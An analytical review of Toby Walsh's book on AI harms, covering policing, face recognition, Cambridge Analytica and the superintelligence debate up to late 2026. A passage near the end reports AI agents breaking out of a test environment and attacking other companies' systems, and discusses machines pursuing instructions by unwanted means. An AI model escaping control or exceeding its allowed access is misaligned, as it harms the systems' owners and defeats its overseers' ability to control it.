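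All these figures count arrests, because nobody knows how many defendants committed crimes that the police never discovered. Software that predicts where crime will happen has the same weakness, and Walsh argues that using it can make the data worse. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime but officers patrol one more. They record more crime there, so the software predicts more there, and commanders send even more patrols.

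Walsh's Australian example is the Suspect Targeting Management Plan. Between 2000 and 2023, police in New South Wales used it to pick out people they expected to commit crimes. Officers stopped, searched and visited these people at home more often, according to Towards Truth's *Pre-emptive policing*. Police had no duty to tell people they were on the list, and Mondaq's *NSW Police to discontinue use of Suspect Target Management Plans (STMPs)* (2023) adds that there was no way to challenge a listing. In 2017 researchers at Walsh's university drew public attention to the programme's effect on young people. UNSW's *Just the tip of the iceberg* (2023) quotes the police watchdog's verdict that its effect on children was, or might be, "unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly discriminatory". The police stopped using it on children in October 2023 and said they would end it for adults by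 December. Walsh calls the programme an algorithm, but it was largely a set of instructions to officers, so it is better evidence of harm caused by people than by software.

### Face recognition

Some bias is easier to fix because no one has to choose between kinds of fairness. Walsh cites a test of five speech-recognition systems, which on average got 35 per cent of words wrong for black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Engineers can try to close that gap by training the systems on more recordings of black speakers, without making them less accurate for white speakers. Walsh has similar hopes for face recognition, which he writes "may one day be less biased than humans" (quoted by Korpela).

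The software has become more accurate. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, covers US government tests up to March 2026. The best system then missed about one in 500 matches between police mugshots, at a setting that wrongly matched different people one time in a million. With photos from a kiosk, where people may not face the camera squarely, it missed about one in 30.

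False matches were still about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans in 2025, averaged over ten leading systems. That may exaggerate the effect of race, because cameras, lighting and labelling errors also differ between countries. The chief scientist of one leading company told FAS that the rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5 in practice. Even a large ratio matters little when errors are very rare, as when someone unlocks a phone, but it matters more when police search a huge database with a blurred image.

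The face recognition software used by British police has recently provided a good test of Walsh's hope. The National Physical Laboratory examined this software, which searches more than 19 million custody photos. At one setting, the software's false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people, as Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The Home Office has bought a replacement, and its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the replacement says that some settings produce no significant variation between demographic groups. So engineers can apparently remove most of the bias that such a test would detect.

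It is less certain that the police want them to. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites documents showing that officials had known about the old software's bias for more than a year. Police forces successfully opposed a change that reduced the bias, because it also gave them fewer possible suspects. In the United States, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. FAS notes that the police arrested him without corroborating evidence. Better software would have helped, and so would officers who understood that such a match is weak evidence.

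Korpela has a different objection, which would stand even if face recognition software became less biased than people. He thinks it optimistic to expect governments always to use it ethically, and he points to China's surveillance of its citizens. Chinese authorities have used face recognition widely to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Software that recognised Uyghur faces as reliably as everyone else's would be fairer in the engineer's sense, but it would also make this surveillance more effective.

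Democracies face a milder version of this problem. Bunnings, an Australian chain of hardware stores, used face recognition in more than 60 shops between 2018 and 2021 to look for repeat offenders. The country's Privacy Commissioner ruled in 2024 that this broke the law. A tribunal partly reversed her decision on 4 February 2026 (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). It held that Bunnings could scan faces without consent for the limited purpose of fighting retail crime and protecting staff and customers. But it agreed that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the scanning and should have done a formal risk assessment. According to the OAIC, the national privacy regulator, the tribunal also confirmed that holding someone's face data even for a moment counts as collecting it.

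The ruling gives Korpela's objection some force outside China. The tribunal considered, among other things, whether the technology was an effective response to repeat offenders, so better software makes it easier for a shop to justify scanning everyone. The commissioner says in OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* (2026) that 45 per cent of Australians now count face recognition among their biggest privacy risks, up from 27 per cent in 2023. A similar case against the retailer Kmart is due to be heard in early 2027.

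### AI on personal devices

Many phones, including those with Apple's Face ID, recognise their owner's face without sending the data off the phone. Walsh wants much more AI to run this way, but Aloni doubts that companies that make their money from shared data will build the devices for it.

Apple and Google have since built them, at least partly. Since 2024, newer iPhones have run a small language model that can summarise or rewrite text without sending it to a data centre, and in 2025 Apple opened that model to other companies' apps. Apple makes most of its money from devices and services, so Aloni's description never fitted it well. It fits Google better because Google relies on advertising, but Google also puts a small model, Gemini Nano, on phones.

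Aloni's doubt still applies to much of what people do with AI. The most capable models are far too large for a phone, so harder requests go to a data centre, and users have to trust the company's promises about their data. Running a model locally also doesn't stop a company from gathering data in other ways. Google can summarise a message on someone's phone without seeing it, and still keep a record of what that person searches for and watches.

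## Technology companies, present harms and superintelligence

Walsh traces much of what goes wrong with AI to commercial motives. Google, for example, gathers so much data because it sells advertising. In Arif's reading of the book, machines behave badly because of corporations' financial interests, and will behave worse as those interests grow. Walsh also blames the make-up and beliefs of the community that builds AI.

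### The people and companies behind AI

Walsh calls the AI community a "sea of white dudes". White men are overrepresented among the people who write AI programs and among venture capitalists, who fund young companies in return for a share of them. He divides venture capital into three roughly equal parts: Silicon Valley, the rest of the United States and the rest of the world.

Joy Buolamwini, one of several women who Walsh thinks deserve more recognition, noticed as a graduate student at MIT that face-detection software missed her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru, who is also on Walsh's list, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, as the companies' own engineers could have done. The programs were wrong about less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women.

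Techno-libertarianism gives the people who build AI a reason to think that governments should not check their work, and the belief also suits their financial interests. Walsh notes that Apple's turnover is larger than Portugal's economy. He also cites an estimate that American companies keep over a trillion dollars of profits offshore. That figure was probably out of date by 2022, because a change in tax law led companies to bring much of the money home in 2018.

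Profit explains only some of the book's cases. Ofqual has no shareholders, and the British police forces that preferred biased face recognition wanted more suspects. Walsh's broader claim, that people are responsible for most of the harm, covers officials as well as executives and is easier to defend.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Profit helps to explain the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2014 about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends too, so Kogan obtained information on up to 87 million people. He passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted that it could match advertisements to voters' personalities. Facebook found out in 2015 and asked the firm to delete the data, but did not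 warn the people affected until newspapers exposed the affair in 2018. American regulators fined Facebook five billion dollars the next year.

Walsh writes that "Facebook can be used to change public opinion in any political campaign" and that machines are now "controlling populations politically", giving the Brexit referendum and Trump's election as examples. But Britain's data regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had not worked on the referendum beyond some early enquiries, and that its methods were mostly standard.

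Research on political advertising also points to much smaller effects. In 59 experiments, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed people advertisements, most of them from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested targeting. In one study, messages chosen to suit each person worked at least 70 per cent better than the alternatives, but the advantage came mostly from one of two policy issues. Matching messages to more than one trait brought no further gain, which casts doubt on the value of a detailed personality profile.

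Small effects can still decide a close election, and Trump's victory in 2016 depended on fewer than 80,000 votes in three states. But his opponent was advertising too, and nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica's targeting changed the result. The case is good evidence that Facebook neglected its users' privacy while its business grew, but it does little to show that machines control how people vote.

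Chatbots may come closer to what Walsh feared. Lin and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss the 2024 election with a language model. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of an advertisement. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and most voters can ignore a campaign's chatbot.

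### Route planning and emissions

The dispute over Walsh's route-planning programs is also about the difference between what a technology can do and what it does in practice. Aloni doubts that their 10 per cent saving helps the environment once people respond to it by consuming more.

If each delivery causes 10 per cent less pollution, total emissions will fall unless the number of deliveries rises by a ninth or more, since 0.9 × 10/9 = 1. Extra use can cancel part of the expected saving, and economists call the share cancelled the "rebound effect". Matos and Silva (2011) estimated this at about 24 per cent for fuel efficiency in Portuguese road freight. At that rate, Walsh's 10 per cent saving would shrink to about 7.6 per cent. Route planning could have a larger rebound, because it saves drivers' time as well as fuel.

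So Walsh is probably right about a single fleet. Aloni's point about same-day delivery is broader, because cheap delivery changes how people shop, which estimates like the Portuguese one leave out. Computing is a clearer example. Chips do far more work per unit of energy each year, yet the International Energy Agency forecast in 2025 that data centres' electricity use would more than double by 2030.

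A tax or cap on emissions would prevent much of the saving from being lost, so the disagreement is about whether governments will impose one. Walsh writes that "power does not trump ethics", and Aloni replies that it shouldn't but too often does.

### Why Walsh puts present harms first

Walsh argued that people should concentrate on AI's present harms because they can only worry about so much at once. He thought superintelligence was a long way off because AI was narrow and had made "almost no progress" towards general intelligence, whereas biased decisions and autonomous weapons were already here.

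The best-known advocate of the opposite priority was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), who thinks a superintelligent machine could end humanity. Walsh illustrates the fear with a machine told to eliminate cancer, which sets about killing every living thing to "get rid of all hosts of cancer". The machine does this without malice, because its instruction left out something too obvious to mention.

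Walsh answers partly by saying that many of his colleagues "are not greatly worried" about superintelligent machines. That may not mean they think the risk is negligible. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts a few months after the book appeared, the median AI researcher put the chance that advanced AI would turn out as badly as human extinction at 5 per cent.

Walsh ranked the danger of superintelligence lower because he thought it was distant, without claiming it was impossible. He had named his previous book, *2062*, after roughly the year by which the experts he surveyed gave machines an even chance of matching people. Arif says Walsh urges readers not to be "overwhelmed" by talk of superintelligence, which is advice about how much attention to give it.

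The ranking depends heavily on superintelligence being distant, because the rest of the book supports Bostrom. Walsh argues that machines "do not have our moral compass" and that nobody can build one that captures human values. In the cancer story, a very capable machine without human values kills everyone. If engineers could build a machine that capable, Walsh's own thesis would give people reason to fear it.

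### What has changed by late 2026

The most advanced AI models are no longer narrow. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says they serve many purposes, whereas conventional tools perform a specific task. Walsh uses such models himself. In *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, an August 2026 interview with the Walsroder Zeitung, he says that AI helps him survey research and prove theories, and that scientists who don't use it will not be able to compete.

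So "almost no progress" is no longer true either. In July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the world was now in the "singularity", the point at which AI's progress runs away from human control. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) replied that AI could not yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter. That is a fair answer to Altman, but it gives little support to Walsh's premise, because a model that stops learning after training can still do many kinds of work, and companies keep training better ones.

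These models have also begun to act in ways nobody asked for. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists several cases from one summer. In July, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Over several months the agents had worked together to break out of a test environment, and they then attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. *Australia urged to hold AI developers liable for harm* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how another experimental OpenAI agent got into a system run by Services Australia, the country's welfare and health payments agency.

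As in the cancer story, the agents in these cases pursued their tasks by means their makers had not wanted, though none came close to killing anyone. More capable machines might be better at understanding what people want, but a machine that understands an instruction's purpose may still not act on it.

Walsh's remaining premise, that present harms are real, has become stronger. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes sexual deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner-profiling software that harms ethnic minorities most, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

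Walsh's ranking may not hold without the claim that superintelligence is far off. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who worried more about climate change than AI until 2026, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) why a small probability of extinction may be enough to matter. With more than eight billion people alive, cutting that probability by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average. A defender of Walsh's ranking can reply that nobody knows how to measure these probabilities, and that anyone could justify almost anything by inventing one. That is a reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible.

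The ranking could also be based on what people know how to fix. Regulators can require a company to test a scoring program on different groups, while nobody has a reliable way to make a superintelligence safe. But regulators can also require companies to report incidents or halt a dangerous system, which would help against both kinds of harm.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball goes further than Walsh. He thinks the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, helped by the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. His main example is the reaction to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Ball complains that reporters hardly asked where such claims came from. He says the real counter-argument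 is about how the industry frames the issue and has little to do with probabilities.

Ball is right that building a technology does not make someone an authority on its future. But a story can be true even if a company benefits from it, and Coxon gave up his job to tell this one. The agents that broke out of their tests are also evidence, however anyone describes them.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, takes the danger of extinction far more seriously than Ball. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as once putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent, and as saying in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was over 50 per cent. The size of that jump supports Ball's distrust of the numbers, but Hinton is still worried. Ball notes that in September 2026, on the television programme *Newsnight*, Hinton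 called another researcher's estimate of more than 10 per cent within the next decade "not unreasonable".

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, raised a more specific worry in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He warned that training rewards machines for results people can measure, which may differ from what people want, and that people could gradually lose control of the future as a result. He may be wrong about where this leads, but the mechanism he describes doesn't require a new kind of machine, and the problem could get worse as models become more capable.

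### Whether the two concerns compete

The argument for ranking present harms and superintelligence assumes that attention to one reduces attention to the other. This argument became public in 2023, after two open letters. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Goudarzi (2023) reports that in May more than 350 people, including Altman and Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

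Four researchers who had written a well-known critique of language models, including Gebru, replied to the first letter in terms close to Walsh's. In PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they trace the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Others thought the letters helped the industry. *Existential Risk?*, an essay from the same year, argues that regulators who spend time preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons have less time for data privacy and monopolies, where regulation would cost technology companies more.

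Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about it but no less concerned about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms, which still worried them more. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and hear from lobbyists.

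British legislators addressed both problems in the autumn of 2026. The human rights committee examined discrimination and privacy, the business committee examined dangerous AI models, and both considered who should pay for harm. The human rights committee found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. A law that put liability back on developers would give them a reason to prevent both biased decisions and runaway agents.

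The concerns do conflict over who should have access to powerful models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it and nobody can withdraw it, so people worried about catastrophe often want the most capable models kept private. Keeping them private would leave them under the control of the few companies Walsh already considers too powerful.

### *God AI* and Walsh's later views

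Walsh has since moved much closer to Bostrom. In a review of Walsh's *God AI* in The Point, Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, reports that Walsh takes the possibility of human extinction seriously. Walsh gives reasons why general intelligence and superintelligence might not be achieved, but he expects AI smarter than people, probably within this lifetime.

*AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an extract that Live Science published on 5 December 2026, is about a careless instruction that leads an advanced AI to disaster. In the myth, Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and then cannot eat because his food turns to gold too. The story has the same moral as the one about cancer. Walsh told the cancer story in 2022 to explain somebody else's fear, but he now treats the problem as a real risk.

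Walsh may also have changed his mind about whether the material machines are made of limits what they can be. *Machines Behaving Badly* says machines are made of the wrong stuff to be moral beings. In Browne's summary, *God AI* asks why silicon should not be able to think, feel, reason and create if meat can. Walsh could hold both positions, because thinking and feeling are not the same as being moral. But his earlier argument relied on machines being unable to suffer, and a machine that could feel might also suffer.

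Browne recommends the book but thinks its longest chapter, on existential risk, is its weakest. The chapter discusses remote dangers such as cobalt bombs, hypothetical nuclear weapons designed to spread lasting radiation, but neglects wars and famines that could kill billions without ending the species. Walsh himself concludes that past extinctions offer only "disappointingly modest" lessons. Browne also objects that Walsh dismisses several groups who fear extinction from AI as "white male geeks" without explaining why their fears are wrong if his are credible. The phrase recalls the "sea of white dudes" and has the same weakness as Ball's argument, since who holds a belief may explain why it spread but not whether it is true.

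Much else in *God AI* would fit in the earlier book. Walsh argues that enthusiasts overrate intelligence and underrate power, and that people have already created superintelligence in the form of corporations. No individual could make an iPhone from scratch, but Apple can. The comparison suggests that superintelligence need not be fatal, though a corporation still depends on employees who can refuse to take part in what it does, or report it. Later chapters return to present harms, including AI that takes people's jobs or reports activists to the secret police.

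Walsh's public statements in 2026 have focused on such harms. In February he attacked Meta, Facebook's owner, while speaking to journalists in Canberra. *'Dangerously unprepared'* (UNSW, 2026) reports his figure, taken from Meta's internal documents, that a tenth of the company's 2024 revenue came from advertisements for scams and banned goods. He compared this to a shop in which one item in ten is counterfeit or illegal. *Some AI risks more subtle than others* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in September he also worried that people may lose the ability to think for themselves.

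Walsh was angriest about the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who killed himself. Raine's parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and helped him plan his death. "I hope they win," Walsh said, according to Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms*. He argued that the company had removed safeguards to keep people using the product. He also criticised the Australian government for dropping plans for dedicated AI laws and ignoring almost all of his advice. Aloni had found the book vague about who would make companies change, but by 2026 Walsh was naming parliaments and courts.

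Walsh was just as critical of Parliament. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before its committee on AI in Sydney to answer for the company's security breaches. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman stayed away. The next day Walsh wrote in *The Guardian* that it was "disappointing" that the committee had not asked harder questions. When he appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those harder questions, according to Brookes (2026) in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*.

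The government has since moved in Walsh's direction. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, proposed mandatory safety measures for AI. Academics comment on the proposal in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026). Later that month, Mitchell reports, an association of Australian security professionals called for developers to bear more legal responsibility when their systems cause harm.
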